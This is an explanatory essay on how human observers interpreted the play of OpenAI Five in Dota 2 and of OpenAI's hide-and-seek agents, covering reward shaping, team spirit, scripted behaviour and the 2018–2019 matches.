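# How human observers made sense of the strategies learned by OpenAI Five and the hide-and-seek agents

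## What the agents were and what observers could see

OpenAI Five was a program that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players fight for control of a map. The AI company OpenAI developed it in 2018 and 2019, and in April 2019 the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It had learned most of its play from games against copies of itself. Nobody had taught it a strategy, and even its developers had no list of the strategies it used. During the first game against OG, the program posted a message in the game's chat that put its chance of winning above 95%. *The OpenAI Five*, an undated account of the match, quotes one commentator as saying, "From our human perspective, this is an even game." OpenAI Five won the game, but its message gave no reason for the estimate.

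### The game

The Dota 2 map is square, with the two teams' bases in opposite corners, Radiant's in the lower corner and Dire's in the upper. A team wins by destroying a building called the ancient inside the other team's base. Three paths called lanes connect the bases. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down the lanes in a constant stream and attack any enemy unit or building they meet. Defensive towers stand along each lane, so a team normally has to destroy the outer towers before it can reach the inner ones and the base behind them.

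Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Killing creeps and enemy heroes brings gold, which buys items, and experience, which strengthens the hero's abilities. To show how much stronger heroes become, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's full technical account of the project, gives the example of a hero that struggles to kill a single creep early on and later kills many with one stroke. A dead hero sits out for a while, unless its player pays gold to bring it back at once (a buyback). There is never enough gold for everyone, so human teams usually steer most of it to one or two "carry" or "core" heroes and expect the others, the "supports", to manage with less. Spectators judge who is ahead by comparing the teams' kills, towers and net worth (the total wealth of their heroes), and a commentator who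 calls a game even is mostly relying on those figures.

A team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Fog of war covers the rest, and good players spend much of the game guessing what is happening there. Before play starts, the teams take turns choosing heroes in a stage called the draft. The full game offered 117 heroes at the time. Some heroes counter others, so a team can badly damage its chances in the draft. A typical game then lasts about 45 minutes.

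### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI trained the program by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and is repeatedly adjusted in small steps to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The adjustments change the program's policy, a function that takes the history of its observations and returns a probability for each available action. The program then picks its next action at random according to those probabilities. Observers should be careful about reading meaning into a single odd move, because the program could have made a different one in the same situation.

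Each hero received 5 points of reward for winning. A single reward at the end of a long game is hard to learn from because it doesn't show which of many thousands of actions deserved the credit. OpenAI therefore used a shaped reward, which also gave points for intermediate events that human players generally regard as good. For example, heroes received 0.006 points for each unit of gold gained and 2.25 for destroying one of the outermost towers. A hero lost 1 point for dying. A setting called team spirit determined how much of each hero's reward the whole team shared.

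Training aimed to maximise the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward at the present step, *r*₁ is the reward at the next step, and γ is a number slightly below 1. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) gives γ as 1 − 1/6300. Each step lasted 0.133 seconds, so a reward 14 minutes away still counted about 37% as much as an immediate one. A policy can therefore learn to give up gold now for a tower ten minutes later, even though no part of the program specifies that trade-off.

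The practice games came from self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against current and past copies of itself. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the other 20%. Without the older opponents, a policy may come to rely on a few tricks that beat its immediate predecessor and become unable to handle anything else. Training began with random parameters. OpenAI (2018) reported that the heroes wandered aimlessly in the first games and were consistently using basic human strategies after several days of training. By the match with OG, the program had played about 45,000 years of Dota, according to OpenAI (2019). Self-play produces a policy and game records but no explanation of where a habit came from, which human professionals, who learn from coaches, teammates and rivals, can usually give to some extent.

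### What was inside

OpenAI Five's policy was a neural network with 158,502,815 adjustable parameters in its final version. An LSTM (long short-term memory) with 4,096 units contained 84% of them. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which means it carries a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from one moment to the next and updates them with each new observation. The hidden state serves as the network's memory and can hold traces of what happened earlier in the game, though no one assigned a meaning to any of its numbers.

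Five copies of this network played as a team, one for each hero. The copies had identical parameters, but each kept its own hidden state. Dota 2 shares vision across a team, so they also received nearly identical observations. Each observation contained around 16,000 values, including positions, health and items. An extra input indicated which hero each copy controlled. The game runs at 30 frames per second and the network chose an action on every fourth frame, which comes to about 20,000 actions in a game, whereas a chess game usually lasts about 80 moves.

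Some early readers were puzzled that five separate copies could act together. OpenAI's first announcement said that the heroes' networks had no explicit channel of communication. The AI researcher Irpan (2018) pointed out in a blog post that they might hardly need one, because every copy receives the state of all its teammates. If a teammate's mana (the resource that spells consume) has just dropped and one of its spells has become unavailable, it has evidently cast that spell. The final version also had a modest link between the copies. Berner and colleagues explain that, for a quarter of the processed input, each copy received the largest value that any of the five had computed. The copies could therefore coordinate without a captain or messages in a language that observers could read.

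The final version of OpenAI Five could play 17 of the 117 heroes, and it could not use certain items that let a player control several units at once. Developers also wrote some of its behaviour by hand, mainly the choice of which items to buy.

OpenAI Five had no plan that a person could look up. A chess program that searches ahead can print the moves it expects, but OpenAI Five did not search ahead. Other researchers had built agents with an explicit hierarchy, in which an upper level picks a subroutine and a lower level carries it out, so observers can see which subroutine is running. Many in the field, including OpenAI's own researchers, had expected long games to require something similar, but OpenAI Five worked without it, choosing one small action after another. Raiman and colleagues called its internal representations "incomprehensible" and reasoned that the LSTM's memory was one of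 the only places where anything like a plan could persist from minute to minute. Any plan there would be a pattern in thousands of unlabelled numbers.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes OpenAI's much smaller hide-and-seek experiment, in which teams of one to three hiders played against teams of one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. The reward depended on whether the seekers could see any hider, with a penalty for straying far outside the play area. The agents learned to use the boxes and ramps even though they received no reward for touching them, and the researchers named six successive phases of play. The standard network had 1.6 million parameters, about a hundredth of OpenAI Five's, and an episode lasted 240 steps, so a person could watch a whole contest in one short clip. Like OpenAI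 Five, these agents learned by self-play and did not explain what they were doing.

### Who was watching

The people who tried to make sense of these agents had very different information. Opponents of OpenAI Five saw only what their own team's vision revealed through the fog, and they could report how playing against it felt. William Lee, a professional Dota 2 commentator known as Blitz who played against an early version, told OpenAI that it "feels like five selfless players that know a good general strategy." This is a useful description of the team's behavior, but it is also a guess about motive. The guess had some basis, because the team spirit setting made heroes share their rewards, though Lee could not have learned that from the play alone. Unlike people who only watched, opponents could try something and see how the agents responded. But they saw little of the other side's position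 and could misjudge their own. Johan Sundstein of OG, who plays as N0tail, told reporters after the match, "I thought we had game one for sure" (The Register, 2019).

Commentators and analysts can see both teams at once, along with the running tallies, and can later review a recording as slowly as they like. OpenAI made the replays of the OG match publicly available to download. Commentators' long experience of human Dota 2 helps them notice unusual play quickly, but makes them less reliable at judging whether it is a mistake, because their sense of good play comes from games between humans.

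The researchers had far more information, including saved versions of the network from throughout training, statistics on its progress, and every number in the hidden state at every step. They could also change something and train again, but this was expensive. The main training run took ten months, so Berner and colleagues did most of their comparisons at a much smaller scale and only for roughly the first week of learning. Access to the numbers also didn't mean that the researchers understood them. In a question session that the OpenAI developer nadipity hosted on Reddit in April 2019, a player asked why the bots would put four wards (items that give vision of an area) on the same spot. Susan Zhang, another developer, replied that the team's theory was that the heroes were clearing space for more valuable items, but that with learned behaviour "we can only theorize". A colleague called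 the program's use of wards a weird mystery. Zhang also recalled that most of the developers, too, had thought the OG game with the 95% message looked evenly balanced.

### Describing, predicting and explaining

Observers of an unfamiliar player may want to describe what it does, predict what it will do, or explain why it does it. People easily confuse these aims, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

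A good description matches the recordings and leaves out motives. Berner and colleagues report, for example, that OpenAI Five moved its heroes back and forth across the map much more often than human teams do. Anyone with the replays can check this by counting, but Berner and colleagues concede that "playstyle" as a whole is difficult to analyse rigorously, and they give the general flavour of players' comments. Prediction requires more than description because the observer has to commit before the event, but it doesn't require understanding. A player who has lost to the same early attack five times will expect it in the sixth game but may not know what triggers it.

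During the draft for the OG match, OpenAI Five paused before choosing each hero. The host, Jorien van der Heijden, known as Sheever, asked why it waited as if it were thinking. Brooke Chan, an OpenAI developer on the panel, laughed and said that the pause was artificial, according to The Game Haus' *DOTA 2* (2019), a report on a games site. The program chose instantly, and the developers had added the delay so as not to rush the humans. Sheever described the pause accurately, and anyone who predicted another pause before the next choice would have been right. But the natural explanation, that the program was thinking, was wrong, and no amount of further watching would have corrected it.

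In that case somebody knew the answer, but with learned behaviour there may be nobody to ask. Berner and colleagues give the example of a hero hitting a tower. The hero may be carrying out a plan to destroy the tower, or it may be dealing the most damage it can in the next few seconds. Both accounts fit the recording, and both predict that the hero will keep hitting the tower. To choose between them, an observer has to create or wait for a situation in which they predict different behaviour, such as a better target coming within reach, or look for signs of the coming attack in the network's memory before the hero sets out.

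Why the agents behaved as they did can also be a question about training, where the researchers could sometimes intervene. At one stage they noticed that all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight whoever came. They thought bunching up brought more reward in the short run but less in the long run, because the team lost the gold and experience in the other lanes. They responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random in training games and deducting 0.15 points for each second a hero spent in the wrong one. When they later compared training with and without this rule, they found little difference, so the rule was probably unnecessary, at least early in training, which was all the comparison covered. The comparison does not show whether they were right about why the heroes bunched up.

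## August 2018: how players and commentators read the first team matches

On 5 August 2018, eight months before the match with OG, OpenAI Five played a strong human team before a large audience for the first time. OpenAI (2018) called the event the Benchmark. The opponents were Blitz, Cap, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander. All five ranked around the 99.95th percentile of players and four had played professionally, though most of them worked as commentators by then.

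The rules differed from ordinary Dota. Both teams chose from a pool of 18 heroes, and nobody could use illusions, which are copies of a hero that an enemy may mistake for the real one. Each hero also had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that carries items from the shop. In a normal game the whole team shares one courier, and the enemy can kill it.

### What people expected

In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, the players disagreed about their chances of winning. Merlini said "Not zero" and Fogged said 20 percent. Filip Wolski of OpenAI thought the match could go either way. The players most feared the laning phase, the opening minutes when heroes stand in the lanes and compete for gold from creeps. MoonMeander worried about "perfect denies" (killing one's own creeps so that the enemy gets less for them) and about an early lead growing out of control.

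That fear came from a different program. In 2017 OpenAI had shown a bot that played one hero against one human, and it had beaten the professional player Dendi with this kind of precision. The five-hero program was less precise. Blitz had watched its test matches in June, and OpenAI reported at the time that he rated its last-hitting (landing the killing blow on a creep, which earns the gold) as about equal to a median player's. It may have improved by August, but the players had little reason to expect five heroes as precise as the 2017 bot.

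Smerity's *What to pay attention to in the OpenAI Five Benchmark*, published the day before, advised spectators that a strange-looking tactic might be a hedge against something other copies of the program often did, since it had learned by playing against itself. Such a tactic could be sound in general without being the best way to beat humans. If the program lost, its odd tactics might show that it had adapted too closely to playing against itself. This advice was sensible, but it relied on the result to interpret the odd tactics, and a team can win for reasons unrelated to them.

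### Three games

In the first game OpenAI Five led 13 kills to 4 after ten minutes. Fogged started a fight that ended with his whole team dead, and the humans surrendered at 21:37. The humans did better in the lanes in the second game, but after 20 minutes the program had more than twice as many kills, and it won at 24:53. For the third game the audience deliberately chose a bad lineup of heroes for OpenAI Five. The program predicted almost no chance of winning, and it lost at 35:47.

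Afterwards Fogged thought his team would have perhaps a five percent chance in a rematch if the program chose its own heroes. He attributed the defeats to the speed of its judgement. He told PC Gamer that human teams walk up to an enemy and wonder whether they are the stronger side, whereas the program "would just instantly know" and attack, often from behind as well. Merlini had not expected the program's heroes to dive (chase an enemy who is protected by a tower) so much. One dive caught him just as the first creeps met, which he said rarely happens in normal play.

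The players summed this up as a lack of hesitation, or of fear. They were right about the lack of hesitation. The network acts at fixed intervals, and Berner and colleagues note that its reaction time does not vary with the state of the game, so it would attack just as promptly if its judgement were bad. Calling it fearless implies that it overcame or ignored a danger, as a human who dives without fear does, but the players could not see whether the danger was there. The rules had in fact made attacking a good deal safer than they were used to.

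They also began to see patterns in which heroes the program attacked first, but only after three games, when the match was over. This may have been their most useful discovery, since a player who knows the next target can set a trap around it.

Another of Merlini's explanations was that, without illusions in the game, the program never had to determine whether the hero in front of it was real. The players, who could have asked OpenAI, at first wrongly supposed that it had banned illusions because its program could not tell them from real heroes. They later learned that OpenAI was worried that human players would face a machine controlling several units perfectly at once. Berner and colleagues give a third reason: supporting control of several units would have added technical complexity.

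### Where the program looked weak

The humans escaped several times by turning invisible, and the program did little to stop them. It also placed wards where they were useless. OpenAI knew of a related fault from when it first trained warding. The network used the same output to decide where to walk and where to place a ward, and heroes tended to drop wards in the direction they were going. The developers suspected that the shared output was mostly serving movement, so they split it into two copies that could learn separately. The network diagram OpenAI (2018) released after the Benchmark shows separate outputs for movement and warding, yet the players still saw awkward wards. Either the copies had not had time to diverge, or the shared output was only part of the problem.

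In the second game, the hero Earthshaker used a well-timed Fissure, a spell that raises a barrier across the ground, to cut off one of the program's heroes. That hero stood still until it died. PC Gamer's reporter thought that it was perhaps confused, yet aware that it was about to die. These two guesses about its state of mind suggest different explanations for why it stood still.

Berner and colleagues later confirmed that the program had trouble with the geometry of Fissure. They also found that, unlike most human players, it placed a low value on Earthshaker when choosing heroes, because this trouble made the hero do worse in training games. This supports what the players saw, but only indirectly. In self-play the same network controls both teams, so if its main problem had been getting around a Fissure, the team with Earthshaker would have won more often and the hero's value would have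 risen. The low value suggests that the program was bad at using the spell. It may also have been bad at escaping it, but the low value is not evidence of that.

The hero may have stood still because the network's input left out the Fissure, as it had earlier left out shrapnel zones, the areas where projectiles rain down. Humans can see these zones on the screen, but the input did not include them until shortly before June 2018. The heroes learned to walk out of the zones because they could register their falling health, but they did not learn to avoid walking in. To a spectator this would have looked like carelessness. In August the network received the nearby ground as a grid of eight by eight squares, which gave the height of each square and whether a hero could cross it. This explanation for the motionless hero depends on whether a Fissure showed up in that grid.

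### Reflexes and vision

Many people who watched the Benchmark doubted that it had much to do with strategy. They thought that the program won because it could see more and act faster than any human. MoonMeander's best example was a moment in the second game when he was about to kill an enemy Lion with Fissure. A courier arrived on exactly the right frame with a healing salve, and the Lion used it at once. "No way a human could have done that," he said. He was probably right, but the network had not learned to fly the courier. Its developers had written the courier's behaviour by hand, so only the instant use of the salve was the network's own. (Fogged killed the Lion a moment later anyway.)

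OpenAI had already raised the program's average reaction time from 80 milliseconds in June to 200 before the Benchmark. It reported no sign that the change had affected the program's play and concluded that the program's strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. But since June OpenAI had also added wards, dropped the fixed line-ups and widened the pool from five heroes to 18, so the effect of reaction time alone would have been hard to isolate. OpenAI also had an interest in the conclusion and published no measurements with it. At most, the change tested the difference between 80 and 200 milliseconds.

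Berner and colleagues give the final version's reaction time as 167 to 267 milliseconds. The network receives every fourth frame, and the game runs for another four while it computes, so its response comes five to eight frames after the event. They compare this with about 250 milliseconds for humans in laboratory tests, which measure how fast a person responds to a signal they are waiting for. In a fight, a player has to notice what has happened, decide which spell to answer with and find the target. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* put a human's pause at critical moments at a second or two. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports that Mike Cook, an AI researcher who wrote about the Benchmark on his blog, picked out interrupted spells and combinations of powerful abilities in the recordings that looked impossible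 for humans even at 200 milliseconds.

The difference in vision was probably larger. A human sees one part of the map at a time and has to click on a hero to check its items. At every step, the network received this information for everything its team could see. Irpan, who had followed the project from the first announcement, thought this let it observe far more than any human could. Canaan and colleagues distinguish unfair input from unfair output. OpenAI Five had an advantage in both, because it could also select a spell and a target directly, while a human has to aim a mouse.

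This matters for Fogged's comments because a player needs to know the enemy's health, levels and items to judge which side is stronger. The program always had this information, while Fogged had to look for it or remember it. The program's quick decisions could have come from better judgement or from ordinary judgement with better information, and three games were not enough to tell which. Berner and colleagues also list the removal of "cheating" observations (their quotation marks) among the changes to the training setup on 18 August, but they do not describe these observations. The Benchmark version predates this change, so it may have received information that a human could not have known.

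### The charge of telepathy

The news site Motherboard went further and called the program's advantages "basically cheating". It pointed out that tournaments had disqualified humans for using programmable mice. Canaan and colleagues quote its line that OpenAI Five "plays like an entire team with programmable mice and telepathy".

Whether "telepathy" is a fair description depends on the date. In the June diagram from OpenAI (2018), nothing passes from one copy to another, which supports the company's statement that the copies had no explicit channel. The August diagram shows a link like the one in the final version, with the copies sharing their highest values for 512 of 2,048 numbers. So by the time of the Benchmark the copies did have a direct link of a kind that human teammates lack, and Motherboard was closer to the truth than OpenAI's June statement suggests.

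But the link can hardly be the main source of the teamwork. Blitz made his remark about five selfless players in June, when the program had no such link and was already beating amateur teams. The copies had the same parameters and nearly the same observations, so each tended to respond to a situation in a way that suited the others. The link also didn't show which copy a value had come from. It may still have helped, but Berner and colleagues published no comparison of the program with and without it.

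### How far the fights could mislead

Cook's more lasting objection, as Canaan and colleagues summarise it, was that skill in a few parts of the game, such as team fights, may give spectators an illusion of wider competence. People readily infer wider competence from such skill in other people, and they are usually right, because a person who fights that well in Dota has normally learned the rest of the game too. Self-play does not guarantee that an agent that fights well has done so.

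The third game gave this some support. In the Reddit thread *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, the pseudonymous writer gwern noted that many viewers thought the program had lost any coherent strategy in the middle and late stages, and that Cook had counted many plain errors. gwern suspected a bias towards the early game, because the training method made long-range planning hard to learn and a program that usually wins early may not need to learn much about later play. Another reader asked whether strong early play might be the best way to play. gwern granted that it might, and suggested that humans could find out by enduring the first rush in exchange for an advantage late in the game.

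The third game could not settle this, because the program had bad heroes from the start. But Berner and colleagues describe its early style in similar terms. They write that it prioritized large group fights over gathering resources, won in under 20 minutes if the fights went well, and had no way to recover if it fell behind.

### The losses in Vancouver

Four days later, on 9 August, the program played three private games against Team Secret, then among the best professional teams in the world. It won the first in 17 minutes and lost the other two in 49 and 39 minutes. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, wrote on Twitter that Secret had spent the first game adjusting to the program's style. This matched MoonMeander's prediction to PC Gamer that professionals would lose a few games, work out the program's strategy and then pull roughly level. Fogged had expected the bots to win at The International,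 the annual championship, held that year in Vancouver, and Smerity had not expected them to lose there.

On 22 August paiN Gaming, a Brazilian team already eliminated from the tournament, beat OpenAI Five in a little over 50 minutes. The next day a group of Chinese stars beat it in about 45. Both games were close for a long time, but people now described the program very differently. At the Benchmark they had said it showed no hesitation. The Register reported that in the game against paiN, three heroes walked in circles at the start as if confused. Others lingered outside the lair of Roshan, a monster whose defeat earns a hero a second life, and cast powerful spells with few or no enemies nearby.

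In a later Reddit thread by gwern, one viewer criticized the second game more carefully, going through the play around the 40th minute almost second by second. OpenAI Five had all five heroes alive against a single human and could have sent them all to attack the barracks, the buildings whose loss strengthens the other side's creeps for the rest of the game. Instead, two heroes chased one enemy away from the base, and by the time the attack came together the humans had paid to bring their dead heroes back. The viewer compared this with the play of the weakest 40 percent of players. Because the viewer specified the better move and when it was available, others can check the recording and disagree.

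### The couriers

Between the Benchmark and Vancouver, OpenAI had replaced the five invulnerable couriers with a single mortal one. Many spectators had complained that the old rule made the games feel unlike real Dota. *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI's report on the losses, explained that with a courier each, the heroes received a constant supply of healing items and could keep attacking towards the enemy's base. In a normal game, a badly hurt hero has to break off and recover. OpenAI concluded that the extra couriers had led the program to develop its "signature high-pressure playstyle".

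Merlini and Fogged had described the constant attacks accurately, but they attributed them to the program's lack of fear or its sense of who was stronger, rather than to the extra couriers. Both men had spent years learning how long a wounded hero can stay in a fight under rules that make healing scarce. The developers were open to the same mistake. In June, OpenAI noted that its heroes moved into the middle of the game unusually fast and gave their supports a lot of early gold. It explained the gold as a way to reach peak strength sooner and win quickly, but those games also had extra couriers.

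OpenAI did not believe that the rule change also explained the defeats, although the program had trained with one courier for less than a week. The games against Team Secret support OpenAI's view, because the program lost two of them with all five couriers in place. Too much else had changed for anyone to isolate a cause. The opponents were much stronger than at the Benchmark, a third party had chosen the heroes, and the game had moved to a new version on 17 August. Berner and colleagues also admit that in the last days before the event they made frantic changes to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step alters the network.

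OpenAI's account of the playing style also lacks a direct test, since OpenAI published no comparison of training with and without the extra couriers. The mechanism is plausible, but it probably isn't the full explanation, because the match records that Berner and colleagues list show that quick victories continued after the old rule ended.

| Date | Opponent | Couriers per team | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
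| 5 August 2018 | Benchmark players | Five | Won in 22 and 25 minutes, lost in 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Five | Won in 17 minutes, lost in 49 and 39 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, Chinese stars | One | Lost in 52 and 46 minutes |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | One | Won in 49, 48 and 32 minutes |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | One | Won four games in 24 to 28 minutes |

The opponents differed in strength, so the game lengths are only a rough guide. Still, by January the program was again beating professionals in about 25 minutes, with one courier. Perhaps pressure works under the normal rules too, and the extra couriers only made it easier to discover. Or the habit may have persisted because OpenAI kept training the same network after each rule change instead of starting over. Rerun, a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch in 2019 with a single courier from the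 start, could help decide between these explanations. If Rerun attacked in the same way, the habit did not depend on the old courier rule. Berner and colleagues report how often Rerun won, but they do not describe how it played.

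## April 2019: explaining how OpenAI Five beat the world champions

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five played OG in San Francisco under much the same restrictions as in Vancouver: a pool of 17 heroes, one courier per team, and no illusions or summoned units. It won the first game in 38 minutes and the second in 21. OG had won The International the previous August, but Irpan noted after the match that one ranking now placed the team eleventh in the world. That ranking doesn't make the result a fluke, since OpenAI Five had also won three private games in February against Alliance, another professional team.

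The first game was still close after 18 minutes, when OG led by 19 kills to 16, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros*. Then OpenAI Five killed three heroes in a row, gathered its team in the middle lane and, within about two minutes, broke through to OG's base and destroyed both barracks there. This was when it estimated its chance of winning at above 95%. The second game was one-sided from the start, and OpenAI Five was destroying barracks by the 17th minute.

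WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* says OG chose an unorthodox line-up for the first game to exploit the program's supposed weakness against early surprise attacks and unpredictable play. Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* says OG might have been probing for weaknesses but was more likely just having fun. Sundstein (N0tail) said afterwards that his team "just had to split them up and exploit their flaws". He told an interviewer that OG would take at least one game out of five and would win very reliably if it could play fifty. He had just lost two games and misjudged one of them, so this forecast is weak evidence. But according to Irpan, he also said the flaws were in how the program played around vision, which is more specific and fits its known trouble with wards.

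### Constant movement between lanes

Dotabuff, a website for Dota 2 players, analyzed the two games in detail and found most of the play familiar. OpenAI Five sent one hero to the middle lane and two or three to each side lane, as human teams had learned to do over some 15 years. The main difference in the early game was how often heroes left their lanes. Human players usually stay in one lane and perhaps switch once, but OpenAI Five's heroes started looking for chances to attack elsewhere as soon as one of them reached level 3. The richer "core" heroes travelled as readily as the supports.

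Dotabuff argued that this makes economic sense. If one of two heroes leaves a lane, the other stays and collects all the experience there, so the team loses little. The hero who leaves pays for a teleport scroll, but a kill usually brings in more than the scroll costs. Three well-developed heroes then fight two, and afterwards one or two of them can do the same in another lane. A human team called CDEC played somewhat like this in 2015 and finished second at The International.

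The description is well supported, since Berner and colleagues report the same movement, and the behaviour was learned. In the question session that nadipity hosted, a developer posting as FakePsyho named early movement around the map as the best example of a behaviour that was easier to learn than the team expected. The developers had thought it would be hard because a hero immediately gives up reward when it leaves its lane. Dotabuff's calculation shows how the habit can benefit a team, but it doesn't show that the network calculates anything similar. The random lane assignments in training may also have contributed, because they gave every hero practice in different lanes, while human professionals tend to specialise, but OpenAI tested those assignments only for their effect on skill.

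### Fighting on very little health

Spectators also noticed that the program's heroes often came out of fights barely alive. In the first game its Crystal Maiden, surrounded and with less than 10% of her health, stayed to cast her most powerful spell, and the team killed three heroes and lost one. Berner and colleagues write that humans are often cautious in this position, whereas OpenAI Five "seemed to" have a finely tuned sense of when such an attack was worth the risk.

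The shaped reward did not encourage recklessness. It valued a hero's health on a curve, so losing the last tenth subtracted 0.44 points and losing the first tenth only 0.10. Dying subtracted another point. The network must have learned to attack with heroes near death anyway because the reward for kills often made up for these losses. This supports the idea that the risks were well judged. But spectators remember heroes who survive with little health more easily than those who die in the attempt, and nobody published a count of both.

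### Even gold and unselfish play

According to Dotabuff, OpenAI Five spread gold and experience more evenly than human teams do. It had no "sacrificed" supports still at level three after ten minutes. For the first 15 to 20 minutes, any of its heroes was strong enough to build an attack around. After that, the heroes who were better at collecting gold pulled ahead, but never by as much as they do on a human team.

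The Game Haus reported that at the end of the first game, the richest and poorest heroes on OpenAI Five's team were just over 7,000 gold apart in net worth, while those on OG's team were over 18,000 apart. Part of this difference comes from winning, since a team that wins its fights earns gold for its supports too. The Game Haus attributed most of it to style. Human supports often hold back so that the carry can land the killing blow, while OpenAI Five's supports used everything they had and let the gold go to whoever hit last. This explanation is plausible, but the figures come from one game and depend on only two heroes per team.

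Berner and colleagues write that as training went on, OpenAI Five began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, which is common in human play. This seems to contradict Dotabuff's account, but both can be right, because Berner and colleagues compare the program with its earlier versions and Dotabuff compares it with human teams. Anyone who saw only the OG match would think the program favoured sharing resources equally, and would miss that it had been moving away from this.

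An obvious candidate for explaining the even gold is team spirit, the reward-sharing setting. If a hero's own actions earn it ρᵢ, and ρ̄ is the average of this amount over the five heroes, the hero's final reward is

*r*ᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is the team spirit, a number from 0 to 1. Suppose one hero gains 300 gold and the others earn nothing at that moment. At 0.006 points per unit of gold, that hero's own reward is 1.8 and the team average is 0.36.

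| Team spirit (τ) | Reward for the hero who took the gold | Reward for each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

OpenAI raised the setting during training, from 0.3 to 1 by late November 2018. From then on, a hero earned no extra reward for taking a kill itself, and it could leave gold to a teammate and go to help in another lane without losing any reward. This would explain much of the play that spectators called unselfish.

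Team spirit accounts less well for the even gold. The five rewards add up to 1.8 in every row of the table, and would do so whichever hero took the gold. With full team spirit, each hero gets the same immediate reward no matter who takes it. If the heroes take whatever gold is closest, it will end up fairly even. But if the network learns that one hero makes better use of gold, the others can leave it to that hero without losing any immediate reward, and the gold will end up uneven. The human comments that Berner and colleagues summarise suggest some movement towards uneven gold over a period in which team spirit was rising.

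The link between team spirit and even gold is an inference. Settling it would require training agents with different team spirit settings and comparing how they share gold. OpenAI did train such agents for a short time, but reported only their skill. A setting of 0 worked best at the very start, and settings of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. The developers expected 1 to be best later on but did not test this. One of Dotabuff's readers asked whether cores or supports were landing the last hits in the lanes. Counting those last hits in the public replays would at least show whether the program favoured its cores early on, before winning fights could even out the gold.

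### Strategies that the developers wrote

Another reader of the article was impressed that the program's heroes weren't selfish. The reader noted that they teleported to help a teammate without stopping to kill one last creep, and bought wards, or dust to reveal invisible enemies, whenever the team needed them. The reader added that this worked even when Gyrocopter and Sven shared a lane, with neither playing as a traditional support.

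The network had learned when to teleport, but a script bought items. It kept each hero stocked with a set of consumables and replaced them as they ran out. The whole team shares wards, so the script also had to choose which hero would buy them. It used an extra output of the network that predicted how each hero would rank in wealth at the end of the game. Berner and colleagues explain that this rule followed human custom, in which the heroes who will end up poorest buy the wards. The developers had therefore built a version of the distinction between supports and cores into the shopping rules. Another reader, to whom the program seemed to do without this distinction, wondered whether players should drop it too.

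In matches against humans, each hero improved its abilities in a fixed order that the developers had written down, but a third reader took the order for the hero Viper as the program's own choice. This reader wrote that human players first improve the ability that helps Viper collect gold, while the program first improved Poison Attack because it put killing before farming. The developers may have taken the order from a human player, since they thank Michael Cohen, who writes as Tortedelini, for "guides and builds".

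| What spectators saw | What controlled it in the OG match |
|---|---|
| Movement, fights, choice of targets | The network |
| Placing wards | The network |
| Buybacks | The network, since 14 December 2018 |
| Buying wards | A script, using the network's prediction of final wealth |
| Other purchases | Mostly fixed lists for each hero |
| Order of abilities | A fixed list for each hero |
| Moving items between active slots and backpack | A script |
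| The courier | A script |
| Choosing heroes in the draft | A search program, using the network's estimates of its chance of winning |

The scripts still reveal something about the program. nadipity explained that the developers tried different scripted purchases and kept those with the higher win rate, so a purchase could reflect what suited the program's style. The network also had to learn to play well with whatever the scripts gave it. In training, the developers randomly varied the items and the order of abilities so it would also be ready for opponents who chose differently. But the readers explained purchases and abilities as the choices of a player with priorities, and they could not have known from the screen that half of their examples were scripted.

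### The stacked wards

Zhang thought the four wards on one spot might be a way of freeing item slots. A script bought the wards, whether or not the hero had a use for them, and the network chose where to place them. nadipity added that heroes often used up an unwanted item as soon as the courier delivered it, especially when their slots were full and an item they wanted had gone into the backpack.

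A player then asked whether the heroes knew they could put items in their backpacks. Zhang replied that a script handled this too. It kept roughly the most valuable items in a hero's six active slots, and the network could not override it. This makes the theory more convincing, because the network had few ways to get rid of a ward other than placing it.

OpenAI had a way to test the theory that heroes stack wards to free their slots, because it had trained a version that managed its own backpack about as well as the script did. The developers removed this ability shortly before the OG match because training had become unstable and they suspected the newest additions. If the theory is right, the version that could move wards into its backpack should have stacked fewer of them. Nobody in the session said whether it did. Heroes with full slots should also stack wards more often than heroes with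 empty slots, which observers could check in replays.

FakePsyho called warding a weird mystery and was fairly sure that the program had been better at it during the Benchmark, although the human players there had already found its wards useless. The theory does not explain a decline. The developer also listed warding among the skills that had been harder to learn than expected, but warned that it was often impossible to tell whether a problem was hard or the team had made a mistake. The reward may be partly responsible, because it included nothing for placing a ward. The network could learn a ward's value only from kills or escapes that the extra vision made possible, perhaps minutes later.

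### Early buybacks

People were most surprised that OpenAI Five spent gold to bring dead heroes back, even early in the game, when human players usually save it. During the match Brockman wrote on Twitter that human players in practice games had often laughed at these buybacks and then lost. This doesn't show that the buybacks helped. By then OpenAI Five was winning nearly all its games, so almost any habit it had would have been followed by a human defeat.

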